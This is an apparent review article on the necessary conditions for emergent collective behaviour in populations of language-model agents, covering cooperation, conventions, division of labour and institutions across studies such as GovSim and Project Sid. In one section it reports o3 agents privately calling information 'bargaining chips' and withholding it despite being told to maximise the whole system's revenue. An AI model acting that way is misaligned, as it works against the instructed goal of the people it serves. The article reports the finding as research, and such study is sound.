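# Necessary conditions for emergent collective behaviour in populations of language-model agents

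## What counts as collective behaviour, and what makes a condition necessary

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop that gives it a description of a situation and carries out the action it picks. Since about 2023, researchers have been placing groups of these agents in shared environments and recording what happens. Sometimes the agents sustain a common resource, settle on a shared word, split up the work or write rules for themselves, but sometimes they do none of this under settings that look much the same. The question is which features of the model, its memory, its goals and its surroundings are necessary for the behaviour.

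Researchers use "emergent" for several outcomes, and "critical" or "necessary" for several relations, so it helps to define these terms before looking at results.

### One agent, one run

Suppose five agents share a woodlot of 100 trees. Each month, every agent chooses to cut between 0 and 20 trees, and the remaining trees then double in number, up to a limit of 100. If everyone cuts 10, the remaining 50 trees grow back to 100 and the woodlot lasts indefinitely. If everyone cuts 20, no trees are left after the first month. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

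Each month, the program collects an observation for each agent (the number of trees standing, perhaps what the other agents cut last time). It writes a prompt containing the role and goal the experimenter chose, the observation, the permitted actions and some lines about earlier months, then sends it to the model. The model returns text, often some written reasoning followed by a number. The program reads the number, the environment removes that many trees, and the program stores a line about what happened.

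Those stored lines are the agent's memory. The model normally retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent "remembers" is text that the program put back into the prompt. An experimenter can therefore remove memory easily. *Shachi* (2025), a software framework for such simulations, splits an agent into a configuration (its identity), memory, tools and the model that does the reasoning, so that an experimenter can change one without changing the others. Removing or disabling one component while holding the rest fixed is called an ablation.

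A run is one complete simulation, which here might cover 12 simulated months and take 60 model calls, not counting conversations. The experimenter also decides whether agents act simultaneously or in turn, whether they can talk, and what each can see. Models sample their output with some randomness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that small variations in one agent's output cascade through later interactions. Two runs from the same start can therefore end differently. A setting produces a given outcome with some probability, and each run is one sample, however many agents it contains.

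*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler version of the loop, in which each model writes a strategy as computer code once and the code then plays every round. This takes little enough computation to allow populations of hundreds, but the model can't reconsider its strategy during a game. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used a richer version in *Generative Agents*, which simulated a small town of 25 agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo. Their program kept a time-stamped list of everything each agent perceived, scored the entries for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. Two or three times a day, it had the model draw general conclusions from recent entries ("reflection"). It also had the model write a plan for each day and break it down into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes ("planning").

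### Four different outcomes

In work on single models, "emergent" usually describes an ability that larger models have and small ones lack, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) mostly surveys this usage. Collective behaviour is instead a pattern in the whole population that no instruction directly specifies. If the prompts name one agent the baker and another the smith, the division of labour doesn't count, because the experimenter specified it. The distinction is not always sharp. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes AgentVerse, a system with scripted problem-solving stages in which agents still volunteered to help one another and conformed when peers criticised them.

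**Cooperation in a social dilemma** can be measured in different ways, which can give very different results. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents choose the cooperative action, which in the woodlot means cutting 10 trees or fewer. Another is whether the resource survives. If four agents always cut 10 trees and one always cuts 20, the cooperation rate is 80%, but the woodlot is bare in the third month.

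**A shared convention** exists when agents all use the same option, such as one word for a good tree, although another would have worked as well. Researchers measure the share of agents or recent encounters that match, and how long matching takes to become established. Most studies use the naming game, in which pairs try to pick the same name.

**A division of labour** is harder to identify. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in an artificial world, defines it as complementary and stable roles distributed across agents. In that study, a prompted annotation step tagged the group's behaviour, and a second prompted step audited the tags. One could also count actions to measure how far each agent concentrates on one task, and for how long. This method is less flexible but does not depend on an annotator's judgement.

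**Rules and institutions** are the most ambitious kind of collective behaviour. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents separate programming tasks but a single shared machine to run code on, so the agents had to negotiate for time. They count an arrangement as an emergent institution if the agents devised it themselves and it still shapes allocations after the round in which it was formed. They sorted more than 1,500 trajectories from eight models into 21 categories of negotiating tactic and norm. One agent honoured an old deal to its own disadvantage on the ground that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." The *TerraLingua* tag for institutionalization is stricter because it requires rules that the group enforces. A promise that two agents keep without any threat of punishment would therefore count as an institution in *SCARCE* but not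 in *TerraLingua*.

These four kinds of behaviour may have different necessary conditions. A convention involves no temptation to defect, because once the others say "oak", nobody gains by saying "elm". Whatever restrains selfish choices in the woodlot may therefore be unnecessary in a naming game. Five copies of one model with identical prompts might agree on a word in the first round with no memory at all, because they share a bias. The same similarity makes it harder to divide labour, since something has to make the agents differ.

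The available results also show that one form of collective behaviour can appear without another. Kumar and colleagues found that institutions required memory from one task to the next and appeared mainly in recent frontier models, while older and lighter models still used conventions such as letting the shortest job go first. Rules can also exist without cooperation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the prompts made agents highly bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs even though punishment was frequent, and the agents who punished cheating were punished in turn.

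### Necessary, sufficient, contributing

The experimenter chooses one outcome with a threshold, such as the woodlot still standing after 12 months, and one component, such as the memory lines in the prompt. The model, the goals, the number of agents and the rules of the environment stay fixed. p₁ is the chance that a run passes the threshold with the component in place, and p₀ is the chance that it passes when the experimenter removes the component and changes nothing else.

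- The component is **necessary** in that background if p₀ is about zero while p₁ is clearly above zero. Without the proviso on p₁ the test is empty, because a woodlot that dies with memory as well as without it is no evidence about memory.
- A condition, or more often a set of conditions, is **sufficient** in that background if runs that have it pass nearly always.
- The component is **contributing** if p₁ is higher than p₀ but a fair share of runs pass without it.

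If 18 of 20 runs pass with memory and none of 20 pass without it, memory looks necessary (how many runs it takes to be confident is a matter of experimental design). If 9 of 20 pass without it, memory is helpful but not necessary. The result depends on the threshold for passing, since memory could be necessary for lasting 12 months but only helpful for lasting two. Similarly, if removing a condition lowers the average cooperation rate from 70% to 40%, that condition contributes to cooperation, but we can't tell whether it is necessary until we define what rate counts as the behaviour being present.

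The definition refers to removing something, and not just to what successful runs have in common, because a shared feature may have no effect on the outcome. In the textbook treatment, "if P then Q" makes Q a necessary condition of P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the counterexample "If you touch me, I'll scream", which would make the scream a necessary condition of the touch. Likewise, if agents in every surviving woodlot exchanged compliments, we could infer compliments from survival, but banning compliments might not affect whether the woodlots survive.

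A condition can also be too close to the definition of the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a summary of a book by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, gives distinctness as the first requirement for one event to be necessary in the circumstances for another. Institutions come close to failing this requirement. If persistence is part of the definition of an institution, then something has to carry a rule from one round to the next, and no experiment is needed to establish that. An experiment can establish which carrier the agents depend on, and for how long.

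Most published interventions test whether a condition contributes to an outcome. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) add one sentence describing a behavioural rule to every agent's profile and compare the run with a baseline that uses the same model, profiles, world description, starting conditions and schedule. They name the outcome and the predicted direction beforehand. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of their 23 rules had 90% intervals entirely on the predicted side. This is good evidence that those sentences affect the outcome, but it does not show whether the outcome could have arisen without them. Liu and colleagues stress that different rules can generate the same overall pattern.

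### Why a factor can be necessary in one design and dispensable in another

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. What the experts mean, on Mackie's account, is that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient, that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it, and that no other sufficient set was present at the time. Mackie calls such a factor an inus condition: an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a set that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient. In symbols, the result P occurs exactly when

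(A and X) or Y

where A is the short-circuit, X the other conditions that go with it, and Y stands for all the other ways of starting a fire.

Now suppose that the woodlot survives only if the agents can tell who has been overcutting, and only if the model behind them responds by holding back when others do. They can learn who overcut from their own memory or from a public ledger at the gate. Survival then requires

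(memory and a reciprocating model) or (ledger and a reciprocating model).

If two laboratories remove memory, the one without a ledger sees every woodlot die and reports that memory is necessary, while the one with a ledger sees no change and reports that memory is dispensable. Both are right about their own design. The reciprocating model is in both sufficient sets, so it is necessary in either laboratory, much as the yellow fever virus, in Mackie's example, is part of every sufficient set for yellow fever. Mackie calls the range of cases over which such a claim holds the causal field, and a claim of necessity is incomplete without one.

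A clean controlled comparison therefore establishes less than people tend to conclude from it. By Mackie's reasoning, if two cases differ only in A and only the case with A has the result, then A is at least an inus condition in that field. Other sets of conditions may also be sufficient, and the features common to both cases may also matter.

Redundancy makes dependence harder to detect. If the agents have both memory and the ledger, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an experimenter who removes components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Only removing both would reveal the dependence. Mackie gives the similar example of a barn full of straw that lightning and a tramp's cigarette set alight at the same moment, when either alone would have started the fire.

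The scheme needs one adjustment for language-model agents. Mackie assumes that some condition, however complex, settles whether the result occurs. Because these models sample their output, "sufficient" has to mean "makes the outcome very likely". That seems a minor change, and other fields with messy causes have been able to use the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar schema became the basis of the sufficient-cause model of disease in epidemiology. Brain researchers met the same problem when they studied injuries to find the area that each function requires. They had to revise that hope, according to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, because different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that an area is dispensable for a task only "given a defined set of conditions".

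### The ablation in *Generative Agents*

The practice of removing components from language-model agents to see what each one does goes back largely to Park and colleagues, who reported that observation, planning and reflection each contribute critically to believable behaviour. Their experiment did not test whether the town's collective behaviour depended on these components.

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents, asking questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" They collected answers from the full architecture and three reduced versions, and had crowdworkers write a fifth set in character. One hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and the rankings were converted to ratings. The full architecture scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 without any access to the memory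 list, slightly below the crowdworkers' 22.95. Because the removals were cumulative, the study does not show the effect of removing planning alone, even on interview answers.

The evidence on collective behaviour came from one run of the full town. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and five of the 12 besides Isabella who knew had turned up. Eight agents knew about Sam's candidacy. The share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

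Park and colleagues never ran a town with reflection, planning or memory removed. The reduced versions answered questions using whatever they could still access of the experiences that full agents had accumulated. Park and colleagues chose this design because re-running the town for each version would have made the simulations diverge and the answers hard to compare. They add that it probably understates the differences between versions. The design is sensible for comparing interviews, and the single run had already cost thousands of dollars. But to study the party, one would want to measure how the towns diverge. There is only one draw from the complete setting and none from any setting with a part removed, so p₀ is unknown.

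Believability scores cannot fill the gap, because accurate individual behaviour and accurate collective behaviour do not always occur together. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated populations with human groups in a repeated dilemma on a network. The simulations could reproduce the collective course of cooperation while getting the spread of individual behaviour wrong. In the town, news might well have spread without reflection, since an agent only has to recall an invitation and mention it, and others can make up for one who forgets. Attendance looks more fragile, since each guest has to arrive at the right time. Of the seven agents who heard about the party and stayed away, three cited other commitments. The other four had made no plan to go, although they told the interviewer they were interested.

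## The language model: ability and inclination to cooperate

Suppose four agents in the woodlot always cut 10 trees a month. A fifth agent that also cuts 10 collects 120 trees over 12 months. If it always cuts 20, it collects at most 60, because the woodlot runs out of trees in the third month. So even a purely selfish agent has good reason to cut only 10, provided that its model can work this out and predicts that the others will keep cutting 10. Another model might make the same choice without forecasting, because its training made it likely to pick whatever option sounds fair.

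Ability here means foreseeing the consequences of an action, including how others will respond. Inclination means a trained tendency to choose the cooperative option whether or not it pays. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), small groups of agents played social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The paper traces lasting cooperation to these same two sources.

In the woodlot, either ability or inclination can produce restraint, but other games can separate their effects. In a one-shot public goods game, for example, four players hold 100 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and splits it evenly among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 200 points, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 100. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player ends up 50 points better off by keeping them,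 whatever the others do. A model that can work this out has a reason not to contribute, so one that contributes anyway does so from inclination or by mistake.

Experimenters can exploit such differences. In the last round of a game of known length, nobody can retaliate, so a model that cooperated only for the sake of later rounds should defect. In a harmony game, cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does, so a model that defects has probably misunderstood the rules. Experimenters can also test the arithmetic separately, put the missing forecast into the prompt, or have the program carry out part of the task and see whether the group still fails.

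### The fishery, the pasture and the river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that became a standard test of whether language-model agents can sustain a common resource. Five agents share a lake. Its fish, measured in tons, regrow by the same rule as the trees in the woodlot, except that the stock collapses permanently if fewer than 5 tons are left. Each month, every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and reveals them, and the agents can then talk freely.

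With h tons in the lake, the group can take x tons without shrinking the stock if 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the sustainable limit is half the stock. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons from a full lake, 20% more than the sustainable 10. The group catches 60 tons, the remaining 40 double to 80, and the limit falls to 8 per agent. If everyone takes 12 again, 20 tons remain and double to 40. That is less than the 60 tons the group would need for a third catch of 12 each, so the lake is empty in the third month.

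GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid priming agents for greed or cooperation.

They tested 15 models, the best of which dated from 2024, with five runs in each scenario. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude-3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models in the main comparison, including GPT-3.5, Claude-3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, never did. Most of these failures were immediate. Agents running on Llama-3-70B emptied the resource in the first month of every run and got 20 units each on average, compared with the 120 they would have got over the year from sustainable use.

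Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. They gave each model 150 questions on each of four skills, such as predicting how the resource would change or choosing a sustainable catch without any group discussion. Higher scores on all four correlated with longer survival, most strongly for the choice of catch (R² = 0.92). The models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, perhaps because the lake involves one quantity and the others involve two. This fits the foresight explanation, but the correlations compare different models, and the stronger models had also been trained differently in how to behave. The questions about choosing a catch also measure inclination as well as arithmetic.

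An intervention by Piatti and colleagues gives better evidence. They added a line to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than the sustainable limit, which the line states, the resource will shrink next month. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" Average survival time rose by four months. The line does not ask agents to be kind, so the improvement suggests that many of them had lacked a forecast rather than goodwill. However, the line supplies the limit as well as the reasoning, and a number that all five agents can see is easy to agree on. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim to test a method of coordination, omits the line because it would supply the agents' reasoning from outside.

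Surviving in GovSim seems to require a forecast, which can come from the model or the prompt and may also come from conversation. No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time when asked on its own, yet groups running on the best models survived about half the time, and their agents agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable level. When Piatti and colleagues removed communication for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Talking therefore contributed to restraint, but we don't know whether it was necessary, because they don't report how many of the silent groups lasted 12 months.

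Piatti and colleagues also varied the goal while keeping the model fixed. After three months, they added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months, which may account for some of the drop. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded it to take less.

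Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with three runs per setting. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the universalization line, but smaller ones failed without it. Curvo and colleagues also mixed DeepSeek-V3 agents with weaker GPT-4o-mini agents, and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. If that holds more widely, not every member of a population needs the ability to cooperate.

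Later work has moved on to other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with a single model in each team so that differences in capability don't obscure the factor it studies. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also attributes most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. It cites Nguyen and colleagues (2025), whose agents managed a common pool better when they explicitly considered the future. However, the survival rates from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

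### Ten generations of donors

In the fishery, an agent that shows restraint benefits from the fish it leaves in the lake. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which agents can benefit from their own generosity only through reputation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. Every round, the program pairs them at random, and the donor in each pair decides how much to give up. The recipient receives twice that amount, so a donor who gives 5 units keeps 5 and raises the recipient from 10 to 20. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, no two agents meet twice, and no agent knows when the game will end. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and the same information one step further back.

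If nobody gives anything, everyone stays at 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the average is 15 after the first round and doubles in each of the remaining 11, reaching 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 units.

After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive and six new agents replace the rest. Each new agent writes a one-sentence strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Recipients in the final round have an unearned advantage, so the experimenters played each generation's game twice and averaged the results, with every agent being a final-round recipient once. They ran the 10-generation experiment five times for each of three models.

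Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change this pattern. But cooperation also failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails if initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the two failures show that a suitable model was not sufficient for cooperation, even in this one design.

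It is also unclear whether ability or inclination explains the difference between the models. The Claude agents may have been more able to write strategies that reward givers and starve free-riders. In the most successful run for each model, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations with Claude and in only two with GPT-4o. Alternatively, Claude may be inclined to write a more generous strategy each time it revises another agent's. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, whereas new GPT-4o agents were often less so. If that drift is the main cause, selection hardly matters. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the donor experiment can't rule this out, and adds a neutral condition without selection to its own design.

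Vallinder and Hughes also tried costly punishment, which let a donor spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's. Average wealth rose substantially with Claude, fell substantially with Gemini and barely changed with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and destroyed much of their wealth, while Claude agents punished in only 0.06%. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise Claude's average wealth, since the prompt included a warning that other agents might punish them. But Claude's results varied so much from run to run that chance could explain much of the gain.

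GPT-4o did best in GovSim and worst in the donor game, so calling a model cooperative makes little sense without naming the game.

### Models trained to reason

From late 2024, developers released models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that these models cooperated less than models without this training in the one-shot public goods game described above. This suggests that poor foresight is not the main obstacle to cooperation.

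The first experiment used a single model, GPT-4o, and changed only how much it wrote before deciding. In 100 trials without added reasoning, it contributed 96 times. With five or six reasoning steps, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the written reasoning reduced cooperation, because the underlying model stayed the same.

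Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials per game.

| Models compared | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

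Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but by very different amounts. Reasoning was neither sufficient nor necessary for selfishness, since Claude-3.7-Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without any special training to reason. The Claude row is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model with and without extended thinking. The other rows compare separate products, which may differ in many aspects of their training.

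Contributing never increases a player's own earnings in a one-shot game, so the reasoning models' lower cooperation may only reflect correct calculation. Li and Shirado therefore also had groups of four play for 10 rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, whose cooperation then declined. With two agents of each kind, cooperation settled below 50%. However, the prompt did not say in advance that there would be further rounds, so the agents lacked the main information a selfish agent would need to plan ahead.

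*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens, and could spend one to give another member one token or to take away three. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts named no goal, so the model's own inclination could strongly influence its choices.

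Agents running on the four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 tokens (Llama-3.3-70B) on average. Agents running on the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its high reasoning setting). About 69% of the contributions from o1-mini agents were 5 tokens or fewer, and agents on the ordinary models never contributed that little. Most of these figures come from five runs, but those for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each.

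This supports the claim that the reasoning models of the time cooperated less, but it does not show that more reasoning means less cooperation. Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose with each higher setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens a round, while its agents used more punishment relative to rewards. Large contributions did not guarantee good earnings among non-reasoning models either. GPT-4o-mini contributed 14.9 tokens on average but earned only 41.4, less than o3-mini at its low setting.

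The content of the reasoning probably matters more than the amount. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from a public goods game, keeping only passages that looked ahead to long-term consequences. When agents could see the last 80 rounds, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which were absent from the training material. In the same study, removing written reasoning also often reduced the loss of cooperation under long memory. The gains from fine-tuning may not be due to foresight alone, because 98% of the selected passages ended in a cooperative choice. The training may therefore have strengthened the inclination to cooperate at least as much as the ability.

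### Able groups that still fail

Greater ability clearly helped in the fishery. The one-shot results show that it can hurt where agents gain by being selfish. An able model may also fail to cooperate even when it gains nothing from selfishness. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using an environment without a social dilemma. Ten agents worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A scripted group completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, sending everything on request and submitting finished work immediately.

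Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange to distinguish lack of competence from withholding. When a program answered all requests, agents only had to ask and submit, so a shortfall pointed to a lack of competence. When the program made all the requests, agents mainly had to send what others had asked for, so a shortfall pointed to withholding. Each model was run five times per condition. The figures below are percentages of the scripted group's output.

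| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash sent information readily but was poor at asking for it. o3 was good at asking but poor at sending, and it performed almost perfectly when the program did the sending and very poorly otherwise. In their private notes, o3 agents called pieces of information bargaining chips and planned to hold them back until others had replied. A small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. The bonus gave no information about how to do the task, so o3 seems to have done poorly because it was not inclined to share.

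The result for o3-mini is harder to accept, because automatic requests should only have removed an obstacle, yet its output fell from 50% to 17%. When nothing was automated, o3-mini agents answered 95% of the requests they received, so they were rarely withholding. The automatic requests may have changed the task in some other way, such as by overwhelming the agents. Even for o3, "inclination" is slightly inaccurate, because there was nothing to bargain for and a model that understood the situation better would have noticed that.

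Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and group output (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models on 38 standard games. Scores for coordination and strategic depth were fairly similar across models, but cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning capability. Differences in training are the obvious explanation, although Affonso's data can't show which part of training is responsible.

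Affonso's games also test cooperation in a known last round, because the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. Its cooperation evidently depended on the prospect of further rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which suggests an inclination to cooperate even without future benefits. Affonso acknowledges that it may instead have failed to reason that defecting in the last round can't be punished later. A population running on either model could look equally cooperative until the last round.

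A harmony game, in which cooperation always gives the higher payoff, tests whether a model understands payoffs. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game, while the older ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did not, so the newer models had become better at recognising when cooperation gives the higher payoff. They still differed in the prisoner's dilemma, where some systematically defected in the last round and others went on cooperating.

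These results show that greater ability does not always help. Models seem to need some grasp of consequences to sustain a resource like the lake, unless the prompt or another agent provides it. But the same ability makes it easier for a model to see when free-riding would benefit it, and whether it then free-rides depends on its inclination and the rules of the game.

### Which models researchers have tested

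The evidence on whole populations comes mostly from older models. The first GovSim and donor game experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the GovSim work described above extends only to GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. Li and Shirado used GPT-4o and o1 in their mixed groups. The newest models Yadav and colleagues tested in groups were from 2025, including o3, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

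Affonso's study includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these frontier models played only against fixed strategies, and only once for each combination of game and strategy. The cheaper models played each combination five times and also played against one another. Differences in opponents could therefore explain some of the gap between the cheaper and frontier models. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

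Extrapolating to other models would be risky. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models over a similar period. The decline at OpenAI may partly reflect model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

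## Keeping a picture of the other agents

The trees in the woodlot can survive when all five agents behave identically, but a division of labour requires agents to do different jobs, such as farming and mining in a village of 30. An agent that knows what the others are trying to do can pick a job nobody has taken, and one that knows how the others feel towards it can choose whom to help. So roles and relationships might require agents to represent one another's goals and attitudes.

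A program can keep a written profile of each of the other agents and put these profiles in the model's prompt. If an experimenter deletes the profiles, the model can still guess what the other agents will do from whatever else it sees.

### Modules that run in parallel

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a report from the company Altera, tested what happens without such profiles. The researchers placed groups of 30 to 500 agents, built mainly on GPT-4o, in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools.

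Each agent has about ten modules that run at the same time and at different speeds, so quick reactions do not have to wait for slow planning. The modules all read from and write to a shared store of information about the agent, but their outputs can conflict. If separate model calls handle speech and action, an agent asked for a pickaxe may reply "Sure thing!" and then wander off to explore. A central decision module, the Cognitive Controller, is meant to prevent this. It receives selected information from the store, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the modules that talk and act. The designers control the selection, so they can make agents more sociable by always including social information.

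The social awareness module interprets what others say and do. In a small test, three characters talked to one agent, and one of them went from affectionate to annoyed and back. The agent's summaries of that character reflected these changes only when it had the module. In another test, an agent playing a chef had limited food and gave more to the characters it believed valued the chef most.

### Relationships among 50 agents

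Ahn and colleagues then ran 50 agents with different personalities for more than four hours. A model used each agent's assigned traits to score how likeable it should be, and the other agents' written summaries to score how much they liked it. Among agents with at least five observers, each extra point of expected likeability was associated with 0.37 more points of actual liking. When the experimenters removed the social modules, this increase fell to 0.16 points, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and opinions were closer to neutral.

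Ahn and colleagues conclude that the modules were necessary for long-term relationships to develop. Their results support only the weaker claim that the modules contributed, because agents without them could still tell likeable agents from unlikeable ones. The gap in correlation also nearly disappears (0.65 against 0.61) if agents with a single observer are included, although the gap in slope remains. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* that the relationship findings come from single runs.

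Alisch and colleagues ran a society of 50 Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agents ten times from the same starting state. Each agent had a fixed persona, a memory it wrote itself and access to three messaging platforms, but no separate social module. In all ten runs, the agents first contacted one another widely and then settled into a few lasting pairs, defined as pairs in touch for at least seven hours in a row. Agents with similar personalities were not much more likely to form lasting pairs. Pairs whose first exchanges expressed strong and similar emotions became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate.

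Lasting relationships therefore don't always require a dedicated social module. But these agents could write notes about one another, so the experiment doesn't show that relationships can form without any record of the other agents. Staying in touch is also different from forming an accurate opinion of someone.

### Roles in a village of 30

The claim about roles rests on a smaller and shorter experiment. Ahn and colleagues ran three simulations per setting, each with 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes. All agents had the same traits and community goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent wrote a "social goal" for itself, such as making planks for a shelter. Afterwards, GPT-4o labelled each set of five goals with the role that fitted it.

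With the social awareness module, the village had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their role. Without it, the agents' roles did not persist and became alike.

Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of roles by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵣ log₂ pᵣ

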